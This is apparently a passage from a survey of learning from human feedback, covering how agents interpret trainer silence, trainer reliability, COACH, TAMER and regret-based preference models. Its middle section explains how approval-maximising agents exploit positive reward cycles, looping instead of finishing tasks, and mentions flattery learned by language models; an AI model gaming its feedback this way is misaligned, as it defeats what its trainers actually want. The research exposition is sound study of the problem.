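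The second study is the better test of learning from silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions. SABL, again assuming a balanced strategy, did so in 23%, down from 53% in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, whose silences SABL ignored. I-SABL also needed significantly fewer steps than SABL to reach a fully correct policy. The two algorithms took about equally long to get 50% or 75% of the policy right, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can identify the trainer's strategy. The study did not include the numeric algorithms, so there is no direct comparison between them and I-SABL.

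Many volunteers dropped out. In the first study, 71 of 126 finished training at least one agent, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. (That makes 97, but the paper's analysis of strategies includes 105.) The results cover only sessions that the volunteer declared finished, so they exclude people who gave up on an agent that wasn't learning. If that happened more often with the numeric algorithms, SABL's real advantage was larger than the percentages show. The volunteers who stayed might also have been unusually patient or consistent.

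### Results with simulated trainers

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test every combination of the trainer's real strategy and the strategy the agent assumed. The agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid, and the trainer wanted it to reach one of 48 possible goals while avoiding one, both or neither of two kinds of obstacle. This gave 192 candidate policies. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the correct one.

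| Trainer's real strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with trainers who relied on it, but the agent still learned, whereas misreading silence usually prevented it from learning at all. An agent that can't infer the trainer's strategy is therefore safer assuming a balanced one. I-SABL did nearly as well as SABL given the correct strategy for balanced and reward-focused trainers, and somewhat worse for punishment-focused ones, though the margins of error overlap.

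I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals from a punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from a reward-focused one. A punishment-focused trainer gives less feedback as the agent improves, and I-SABL treats silence as approval. This would be an efficient way to teach, but almost none of the real participants chose it.

These simulations are a best case because the trainers produced feedback from the same model that the agents assumed, with the same error rate, and I-SABL had only three strategies to choose from. Real people can change what they mean by silence. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes, then switched to rewarding correct moves at random once the dog had improved. The volunteer's silence at first meant "wrong" and later meant very little, but I-SABL treats μ+ and μ− as fixed for the whole session.

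### Trainers who approve near-misses

In the rat task an action is either right or wrong, but often the distinction is less sharp. Someone who likes a reading lamp at 60% brightness may well approve of 70%. An algorithm that takes approval to mean "exactly right" will stop too early, or will treat the feedback as contradictory when 60% earns approval too.

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, replaced the sharp distinction with a bell curve. If the trainer's preferred action is λ and the agent chooses a, then

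P(approval) = μ+ × e^(−(a − λ)²/2σ²)

P(disapproval) = μ− × (1 − (1 − ε) × e^(−(a − λ)²/2σ²))

and the trainer is silent the rest of the time. In these formulas, μ+ and μ− are maximum rates of explicit feedback, not rates of silence, and ε is a small constant that leaves some chance of disapproval even for a perfect action. The width σ measures the trainer's tolerance. With μ+ and μ− at 0.9, σ at 1 and ε at 0.01, the preferred action earns approval 90% of the time. An action one step away earns approval 55% of the time and disapproval 36% of the time. Two steps away, the figures are 12% and 78%. Their algorithm, ABLUF, alternates between estimating the preferred actions and adjusting σ to fit the feedback.

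In one test, 40 students taught a system which of a lamp's ten brightness levels they wanted while reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed 6.0 steps per activity on average and I-SABL needed 8.2. When the students set the lamp themselves, they took 7.9 steps because they tended to overshoot. Someone who found the light too bright would often choose a very dark level and then have to work back up.

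Giving feedback was quicker than choosing directly, perhaps partly because of how He and colleagues defined success. They treated the level at which a student felt comfortable and stopped as the student's true preference, so a student who settled for a near-miss counted as a success. In a second test, 40 people trained a virtual dog to choose among six positions along an edge, and ABLUF again beat I-SABL. In this test, the chance of catching the rat followed a bell curve, falling with distance, which is the shape ABLUF also assumes for feedback.

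Simulations suggest that the method doesn't depend entirely on this shape. The researchers generated trainers with random feedback probabilities, requiring only that the best action be the most likely to earn approval and the least likely to earn disapproval. ABLUF still outperformed I-SABL. However, ABLUF needs information about which actions are close to one another, which is obvious for brightness levels but not for actions such as picking up a spoon and opening an oven.

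### Estimating how reliable each trainer is

Advise must be given C in advance and keeps it fixed. It treats ten approvals and eight disapprovals the same as two approvals and no disapprovals, although the mixed feedback suggests that the trainer is not very reliable. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate C for each of several trainers while the agent learns.

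Their method checks the trainer's labels against the agent's own experience. Suppose the agent gives an action a 0.9 probability of being best, and a trainer has approved it three times and disapproved once. Each approval is then correct with probability 0.9 and the disapproval with probability 0.1, so the estimate of C is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.70. The new value of C changes how much the agent trusts the feedback, which changes the 0.9 probability, so the algorithm repeats the calculation. It then averages the results over the situations the agent meets.

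Here the agent needs the reward from the environment to tell a trainer who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. With only two actions and no reward, a trainer who is right 80% of the time and favours left would produce the same labels as one who is wrong 80% of the time and favours right.

Once the agent knows each trainer's reliability, C, it combines their feedback by multiplying the odds that an action is right by C/(1 − C) for each approval. Approval from a trainer with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, while approval from one with C = 0.2 divides them by 4. If both approve, even odds become 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. An agent that assumed C = 0.8 for both would calculate a probability of 0.94.

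Yamagata and colleagues tested this in the same small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent's estimates of C converged on the true values, and it earned more reward than an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because an agent can reverse the advice of a trainer it has learned is usually wrong. When the agent wrongly assumed C = 0.8 for such trainers, their feedback severely harmed its performance.

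Human trainers probably make mistakes more often in some situations than in others. If someone is right 95% of the time in easy situations and 30% of the time in hard ones, a single C would make the agent trust their feedback too little in easy situations and too much in hard ones. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for groups of states, which would need more feedback for each group. Reliability may also vary from moment to moment. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 people on three games and found that nearly identical-looking stretches of play received very different ratings at different times.

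*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines online estimates of reliability with a rule for when to ask. The agent requests feedback where it expects to learn most, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all actions seem equally good. Another limit of Advise is that it keeps a separate count of labels for every state, so it can't handle states it has never seen. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz address this by training a neural network to generalise from labelled states to similar ones. In simulation, their version matched or beat the alternatives on average.

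### Why consistency matters more than frequency

A trainer with limited time may do better to give fewer, more careful judgements. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. Its trainer, another artificial agent, sometimes suggested the next action. The researchers varied how often the trainer gave advice and how often the advice was right.

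When advice came a quarter of the time and was right 75% of the time, the robot did hardly better than it did alone. At 80% accuracy the results were still close to those without advice, and at 95% they were close to those with perfect advice. More frequent advice did not make up for poor advice, and at 75% accuracy it slightly reduced the reward.

The task penalizes mistakes heavily. For instance, picking up the cup while holding the sponge ends the attempt and deducts a full point. A robot that obeyed advice at every step would have about a 6% chance of getting through ten steps without an error if the advice was right 75% of the time, and about a 60% chance if it was right 95% of the time. When the advice was poor, robots that ignored three-quarters of it did better than those that always obeyed.

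These robots had no estimate of the trainer's reliability, so they couldn't give bad advice less weight. An agent that knows C can make up for unreliable feedback with more of it, but it needs a lot. Under the model behind Advise, one judgement from a trainer with C = 0.9 moves the log-odds towards the truth as far, on average, as about three from a trainer with C = 0.75 or about 22 from one with C = 0.6.

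Cruz and colleagues also found that the best performer was not the best trainer. One agent nearly always took the shortest route through the task and collected a total reward of 333 during its own training. Another explored both routes and collected −13. Robots advised by the second agent learned faster and collected more reward. The first agent had barely visited many of the situations a learner reaches after a mistake, so it gave poor advice there.

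### Silence from robot operators and chatbot users

Recent work applies similar models to situations where people react only occasionally. *GAINS* (2026) concerns robots whose human operator can take over the controls. The operator may disapprove of what the robot is doing but not step in, because the robot may make many small movements each second and the operator may be tired. *GAINS* therefore models the decision to step in as partly random, with probabilities that depend on what is happening and what has happened so far.

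Chatbot users are silent most of the time. Some copy an answer they like, but many read a good answer and move on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model on such behaviour. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. If y is the probability of liking the answer and t the probability of acting, then

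P(liked, given no copy) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

Suppose 60% of users would like an answer. If it gives factual information and 80% of satisfied users would copy it, the absence of a copy lowers the probability that a user liked it to 0.23. If it is casual conversation and only 5% of satisfied users would copy it, the probability is still 0.59. The idea is the same as in I-SABL, except that the rate of silence now varies from answer to answer.

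The ImplicitRM method trains one network to estimate y and another to estimate t. The table shows R² on three sets of rated answers. An R² of 1 means the reward model predicts the original ratings perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average rating.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
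| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, something several older methods also do. The gap is widest when few satisfied users react. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers got a reaction and about 0.10 when 90% did.

Wang and colleagues simulated silence by taking answers that already had ratings, which in UltraFeedback came from an AI model, and hiding most of those ratings according to a rule they designed. The results therefore don't show whether the method can recover the reasons why actual users stay silent. Their proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that it has already correctly estimated how likely a user is to like an answer and how likely a user who likes it is to act on it, for example by copying it. Estimating these two probabilities is the difficult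 part, because the rate of copying gives only their product. If users copy an answer 30% of the time, perhaps 30% like it and all of those copy it, or perhaps 60% like it and half of those copy it. More copying data would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

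## Why does maximising approval produce behaviour the trainer did not want?

An agent that treats feedback as reward, unlike Advise and SABL, searches for the policy that collects the most approval. That policy can differ from the one the trainer wants, even when every reaction is sensible and the agent learns none of the flattery that language models learn. A trainer judges one step at a time, but a reinforcement learning agent adds the judgements up, so a dog that keeps almost finishing a task can collect more praise than one that finishes it.

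### A loop that pays better than finishing

Suppose a dog has to walk along a row of three tiles and into a house at the end. It starts on the first tile, so it needs three steps forward. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the task ends when the dog enters the house.

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, walking straight into the house is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85.

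If the dog steps forward and back for ever, it receives 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and so on. One round trip is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. Each later trip starts two steps after the one before, so it counts for 0.95² = 0.9025 times as much. The total is

0.525 × (1 + 0.9025 + 0.9025² + …) = 0.525 / (1 − 0.9025) = 5.38.

The dog can do even better by walking to the last tile and then stepping back and forth there, which is worth 6.12. It would look to the trainer as if the dog had learned nearly the whole task but stopped short of the door.

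In general, take any series of n steps that brings the agent back to where it started, with feedback f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁ along the way. The series is a positive reward cycle if

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹fₙ₋₁ > 0.

Repeating the cycle forever is worth this sum divided by 1 − γⁿ. The agent will prefer the cycle if that is more than finishing from the same place is worth. The comparison depends heavily on the discount factor. The table shows the comparison for a dog on the last tile, where entering the house earns 1.

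| Discount factor γ | Value of stepping back and forth for ever | What the dog does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | Enters the house |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | Enters the house |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | Loops |
| 0.95 | 4.62 | Loops |
| 0.99 | 24.62 | Loops |

At γ = 0.95, a trainer could stop the agent from looping by rewarding the final step with 5 instead of 1, by punishing steps back with −0.9 instead of −0.5, or by giving only 0.6 for the earlier steps forward. At γ = 1, no final reward is large enough, because repeating a positive cycle forever yields infinite total reward.

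### How people create these loops

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people avoid such loops when they teach. In the study, 39 Mechanical Turk workers trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog had to learn to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right corner, staying on a path along the left and top edges and off the garden that filled the other four tiles. Participants watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

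The researchers then added up each person's responses along a circular route that follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that maximised this feedback would keep walking through the garden and never go into the house.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), participants were asked what the dogs would prefer, and 35 of the 39 thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all. This suggests that most of them did not believe a dog would mind the scoldings more than it enjoyed the praise.

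The 2019 paper reanalyses this experiment and adds several others. In the reanalysis, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn endless praise by walking up and down the path. Most of these 16 had mentioned going to the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it.

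Ho and colleagues explain both habits by saying that people use feedback to communicate. A parent who gives a child sweets for using the toilet expects the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, not that toilets are a good source of sweets. When the researchers replaced the slider's labels with purely physical feedback for 40 people and purely verbal feedback for another 40, the results hardly differed: 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second created at least one loop.

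These participants had no chance to see a dog improve. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog for eight simulated days. The dog followed a fixed script in which it improved, performed perfectly for two days and then walked the circular route. This time the route earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People therefore withdraw some of their praise once an agent has learned a task. But an agent that maximises praise may never learn the task, because it starts looping first.

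The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 participants, in which the dog, or in one case a virtual four-year-old, actually learned from the feedback. Some participants taught an agent that maximised reward, and others taught an agent that used feedback to infer the target policy, much as SABL does. Both kinds of agent learned to stay on the path, but participants were much more successful at teaching the inferring agents to reach the goal. Participants teaching reward-maximising agents did not reduce their praise for the intermediate steps, even as the agents exploited it.

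The task wasn't too hard for a reward-maximising agent, since every type of agent learned it when simulated trainers gave a large reward at the goal and punished backward steps. But the agents that were best at maximising reward were generally the hardest for people to train, so a more capable algorithm would have made the problem worse.

Ho and colleagues designed the grid to expose this problem. The sessions lasted only ten simulated days of at most ten steps each, so people might have adapted with more practice. The virtual learners also had no motives apart from the feedback, whereas a real dog gets tired or wants to go indoors. Real dogs and children do learn from praise. Ho and colleagues think this is probably because dogs and children also treat praise as communication, but their experiments did not test this.

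### Praise, foresight and tasks that end

The same problem appears in other tasks. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used feedback that 19 people had given in an earlier study while training a simulated car to climb a hill. The researchers fitted a model to each person's feedback and trained a new agent on the model's predictions. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. As γ rose, the agents collected more predicted approval and got worse at the task.

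The original trainers had been teaching an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, so their feedback may have suited short-sighted agents. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze with 30 positions. They randomly assigned 42 trainers to robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Again, robots with higher discount factors did worse. The difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0006), even though the groups had only ten and seven people.

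Of the 42 sets of feedback, 35 (83%) contained at least one cycle with a positive total. People's tendency to give more reward than punishment makes such cycles likely, but half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward also created one, because such a cycle needs only a few generously rewarded steps.

Trainers of the more far-sighted robots gave a larger share of punishments, and one reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ho and colleagues' finding that people don't adapt, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ho and colleagues compared the praise people gave for the same correct steps. Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment, and a robot going round in circles makes more wrong moves to punish even if its trainer's habits stay the same.

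Looping earns more reward than finishing in these tasks partly because finishing ends the praise. Knox and Stone tried putting the robot back at the start whenever it reached the water and letting it count later rewards as a consequence of its earlier actions. If the dog in the first example returned to the first tile each time it entered the house, it could earn 1 at every step by always going forward. At γ = 0.95 this is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, compared with 6.12 for the best loop.

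The change worked in the maze. Among 107 new trainers, success was about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone call this the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward.

But the method has only been shown to work when the robot can recalculate the value of every position many times per second, which is feasible with 30 positions but not in most real tasks. When the researchers used an algorithm that mostly updated positions near the robot, far fewer robots learned the task. They suspect that praise made familiar positions look valuable while unexplored ones kept their initial value of zero, so the robots stayed where they were.

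### TAMER and the cost of short-sightedness

A simpler solution is to ignore future feedback. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, divides each piece of feedback among the agent's most recent actions, since people take a moment to react. It then trains a model to predict how much feedback each action would receive in each state. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The dog on the last tile compares +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, so it enters the house.

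Earlier researchers had chosen lower discount factors (γ) without identifying the reason. When programmers write the reward function, they rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that systems learning from human feedback used lower values, such as 0.75 for the cake-baking robot and 0.7 for Cobot. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

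TAMER's short-sightedness makes more work for the trainer. A far-sighted agent can learn that the water is the goal and find its own way there, but TAMER has to learn which action earns approval in each state. Knox and Stone call this micromanagement. To measure its drawbacks, they took robots that had learned to reach the water in the version of the maze that returned them to the start, then blocked the usual route. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way, but none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did.

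Making the agent short-sighted (γ = 0) also doesn't help with every kind of trainer. Some of Ho and colleagues' participants praised a dog for any step along the path. If going forward and going back both earn 0.5, a short-sighted agent values both equally.

A robot trained with TAMER can abandon a behaviour after being rewarded for it. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together. When they later showed the robot both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward.

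This happened because TAMER treats each reward as a sample of the correct score. Suppose it had learned to predict 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the trainer then gives a single reward of 1 for staying, meaning "good", the prediction for staying drops. Once it falls below 3, the robot drives forward, as if it had been punished for staying.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

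A trainer can have a consistent reason to praise a behaviour less as it becomes routine. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for playing the right notes but criticise an advanced student for playing the same notes without expression. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people similarly judge an agent's actions against its current behaviour. TAMER, SABL and Advise are instead based on the assumption that feedback depends only on the action and the trainer's goal.

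To test this, the researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They told some workers that the dog was "bad" at the task, some that it was "alright" and some that it was "good". In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. The bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows how workers rated the first step of that round on a scale from −50 to 50.

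| The dog's behaviour in earlier rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise a step when it was an improvement and criticise the same step when it wasn't. An agent that takes praise to mean that an action is correct would conclude from the praise in the first group that the detour was the target policy, when the trainer only meant that it was better than crossing the green tiles.

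MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback of this kind resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. For an agent with policy π,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. V^π(s) is the expected total if it follows π from s onwards. Suppose three actions in s have Q values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's policy stays the same in every other state. The table shows how the advantage of each action changes with the agent's policy in s.

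| Action | Q value | Advantage if the agent usually takes the worst action | If it usually takes the middle one | If it usually takes the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Middle | 5 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Best | 10 | +10 | +5 | 0 |

The numbers match three strategies that animal trainers use. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the action becomes a habit. Larger improvements get more praise than smaller ones. The trainer praises the middle action when the agent has been doing worse, then criticises it once the agent can do better.

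The experiment fits this account only partly. If feedback exactly matched the advantage, the alright dog would have received about zero for doing what it always did, and the good dog would have received the harshest ratings. Instead, the alright dog's ratings were clearly negative and did not differ significantly from the good dog's. Perhaps workers expected some progress by the third round and were disappointed.

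Ho and colleagues' results also fall between the two accounts. Praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved, as it would if it tracked the advantage. But after seven perfect days, a correct step still earned about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1, even though the advantage of a step the dog always takes is zero.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It doesn't predict future approval or add it up. It uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly:

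Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this formula, θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, f is the feedback, and α controls the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, keeps common actions from being favoured just because they receive feedback more often.

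The dog on the row of tiles shows how this avoids the loop. Let p be its probability of stepping forward, and let p itself be the number that COACH adjusts. After a step forward with feedback f₊, the algorithm adds αf₊/p. After a step back with feedback f₋, it subtracts αf₋/(1 − p). Since these steps occur with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average change is

p × αf₊/p − (1 − p) × αf₋/(1 − p) = α(f₊ − f₋).

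If the trainer gives +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, p rises by 1.5α per step on average until the dog always goes forward. The calculation ignores the praise the dog could get by going round again. As with TAMER, a trainer who praises both directions equally teaches the dog nothing.

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH's average update points in the direction that increases the agent's expected reward fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This guarantee applies to an ideal trainer who knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but real trainers have to estimate this by watching. Ho and colleagues' participants were good at it. Their daily ratings of a dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, although they were less accurate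 about how much it had improved since the day before.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements about 30 times per second, while the trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. COACH linked each signal to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier and gave some credit to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the credit halved with roughly every half second further back in time. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

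The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each: following a ball, hiding from it, approaching it when it was far away and backing off when it was close, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. The trainer taught the last behaviour with a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave it feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, which depended on combining earlier lessons or rewarding a long sequence.

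These results show that COACH can learn quickly on real hardware, but they provide little evidence about how well it would learn from untrained users. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed to exploit, including gradually withdrawing praise. The comparison with TAMER was also informal and involved only one robot.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

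The same question arises when people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour. They could be judging what happened in each clip or how well the agent acted. Most systems assume people judge what happened, and apply the logistic model of choice to the partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes an alternative in which people prefer the clip with less regret. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

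regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end).

Suppose people compare two clips of an agent that starts five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

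Regret also allows for luck. A driver who takes the quicker road and gets a flat tyre arrives late but made the right choice. The full version of the model removes the effect of chance from each step, so the best available decision has zero regret whatever the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. They differ most for short clips from the middle of a task.

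A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages over the best possible policy, with the sign reversed, whereas COACH uses advantages over the agent's current policy. The regret model therefore gives a clip the same score whether the agent is a beginner or an expert, so it would not explain why the workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study praised the bad dog for a step that they criticised in the good one.

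*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that regret describes real human preferences better than partial return does. If so, the model that many existing systems fit to people's comparisons is an estimate of the optimal advantage, but those systems treat it as reward. The paper examines the consequences of this mistake.

In the walk to the goal, a step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0 because it is the best move. A step away has an optimal advantage of −2 because the agent takes that step and then needs another to undo it. Every round trip therefore adds −2 to the total, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages can't gain from a loop. Maximising this sum is a mistake, but it does no harm in this example if the advantages are exact.

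However, comparisons don't determine the exact rewards. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A system could fit the data just as well with 1.2 for a step towards the goal and −0.8 for a step away. Every round trip then earns 0.4, so the positive reward cycle returns and an undiscounted agent will never finish, even though nobody praised it for looping.

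The agent can avoid this by choosing the action with the highest learned advantage at each step, since adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest. TAMER uses the same rule. The rule is not short-sighted here because the optimal advantage already takes the future into account. But an advantage describes which moves are good in a particular environment. If someone blocks the usual route, the agent needs new advantages, whereas a reward for reaching the goal would still be correct.

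*SP3O* (2026) accepts the criticism of partial return, agreeing that people often prefer a clip that ends closer to the goal even when the rewards are equal. But it objects that the alternative, the regret model, assumes knowledge of how every action changes the situation, and it proposes a model between the two that needs less of this knowledge. The objection matters most for non-expert trainers. Someone who has never played Tetris can see that a row has disappeared but may not know whether a better placement was available.

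## When is imperfect human feedback more useful than an ideal teacher's?

Someone who knows one perfect way to do a task can be a worse trainer than someone who does it less well but recognises several good ways. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues compared ordinary people with a simulated trainer whose policy won every game. Agents learned faster from the people, although the researchers had expected the simulated trainer's feedback to be better.

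### People who approve of more than one strategy

The 26 volunteers came from a university campus. They played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback, and then watched recorded games on two boards. Pac-Man paused after every move so they could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average they pressed neither key 30% of the time.

The simulated trainer judged the same recorded moves by comparing them with a policy that always wins, which the researchers had found using Q-learning. It approved of moves that matched the policy, disapproved of moves that didn't, and stayed silent about moves that had never come up during Q-learning.

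The researchers then gave each set of feedback to a new agent, which played 1,000 games. The agent learned from the game's points and from the feedback, which it incorporated using a version of Advise's formula with C fixed at 0.7. It earned 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for meeting a ghost and 1 for each step. Agents eventually master these boards without help, so the researchers averaged the score over all 1,000 games, which favours agents that learn early.

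| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The simulated trainer's feedback added 18 points on each board, while people's feedback added 36 on one and 59 on the other. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat 30 learning runs from the same person's feedback as independent. But even if all the variation came from differences among the 26 people, chance probably wouldn't explain gaps this large.

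Cederborg and colleagues found that the simulated trainer had disapproved of moves that were good ways to win. Suppose the last two pellets are equally far from Pac-Man, one to the left and one to the right, with no ghost nearby. If the simulated trainer's policy goes left, it marks a move to the right as bad, and the agent gives that move a 0.3 probability of being good. A person might well approve of both moves, so each would get a probability of 0.7. The simulated trainer did better in emergencies, where only one move would escape a ghost.

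A simulated trainer that recognised every winning policy would not have made this mistake. The experiment therefore shows that people can beat a narrow expert, but not whether they could beat an ideal teacher. The simulated trainer may also have lost some points because it could give feedback only on moves it had encountered before.

### What people do when they know how an agent reads silence

After the first round, Cederborg and colleagues told 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same moves again, in mirrored videos that looked like new games.

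| Instruction about silence | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means Pac-Man could have done better | 459 | 410 |

The "no mistake" instruction eliminated people's advantage over the simulated trainer on the second board and most of it on the first. This may be because its wording set a standard close to the simulated trainer's. It asked volunteers to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure a move was the best one. The other instruction let people approve of any reasonable move and had little effect. Because the instructions changed both people's standards and the meaning of silence, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

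The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Using the feedback from the first round, agents learned faster if they counted silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean the opposite.

That seems to conflict with the results from dog trainers, whose silence usually followed a mistake. But the experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and most of their moves were probably sensible. Suppose 80% of the moves are good and a volunteer ignores 30% of moves at random. Then 80% of the ignored moves are good, and an agent that copies them will improve even though the volunteer meant nothing by the silence. Cederborg and colleagues tested this by inventing feedback that approved of every recorded move. It worked significantly better than feedback that disapproved of every move, so the benefit of treating silence as approval may be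 weak evidence of what people intend.

### Biased choices that reveal a preference

An agent can also infer what people want from their choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that choices shaped by some biases reveal more about what a person wants than perfectly rational choices do, provided that the agent models those biases correctly.

For example, a student can eat a biscuit now or walk three minutes to a bakery for a cake worth 4 to them. An agent is trying to infer whether the biscuit is worth 1 to the student, because they like biscuits, or 0, because they don't care for them. A patient student discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.95 per minute, so the cake is worth 4 × 0.95³ = 3.43 now. For an impatient student with γ = 0.5, it is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.50.

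| Student | Choice if the biscuit is worth 1 | Choice if the biscuit is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Cake (3.43 against 1) | Cake (3.43 against 0) |
| Impatient | Biscuit (0.50 against 1) | Cake (0.50 against 0) |

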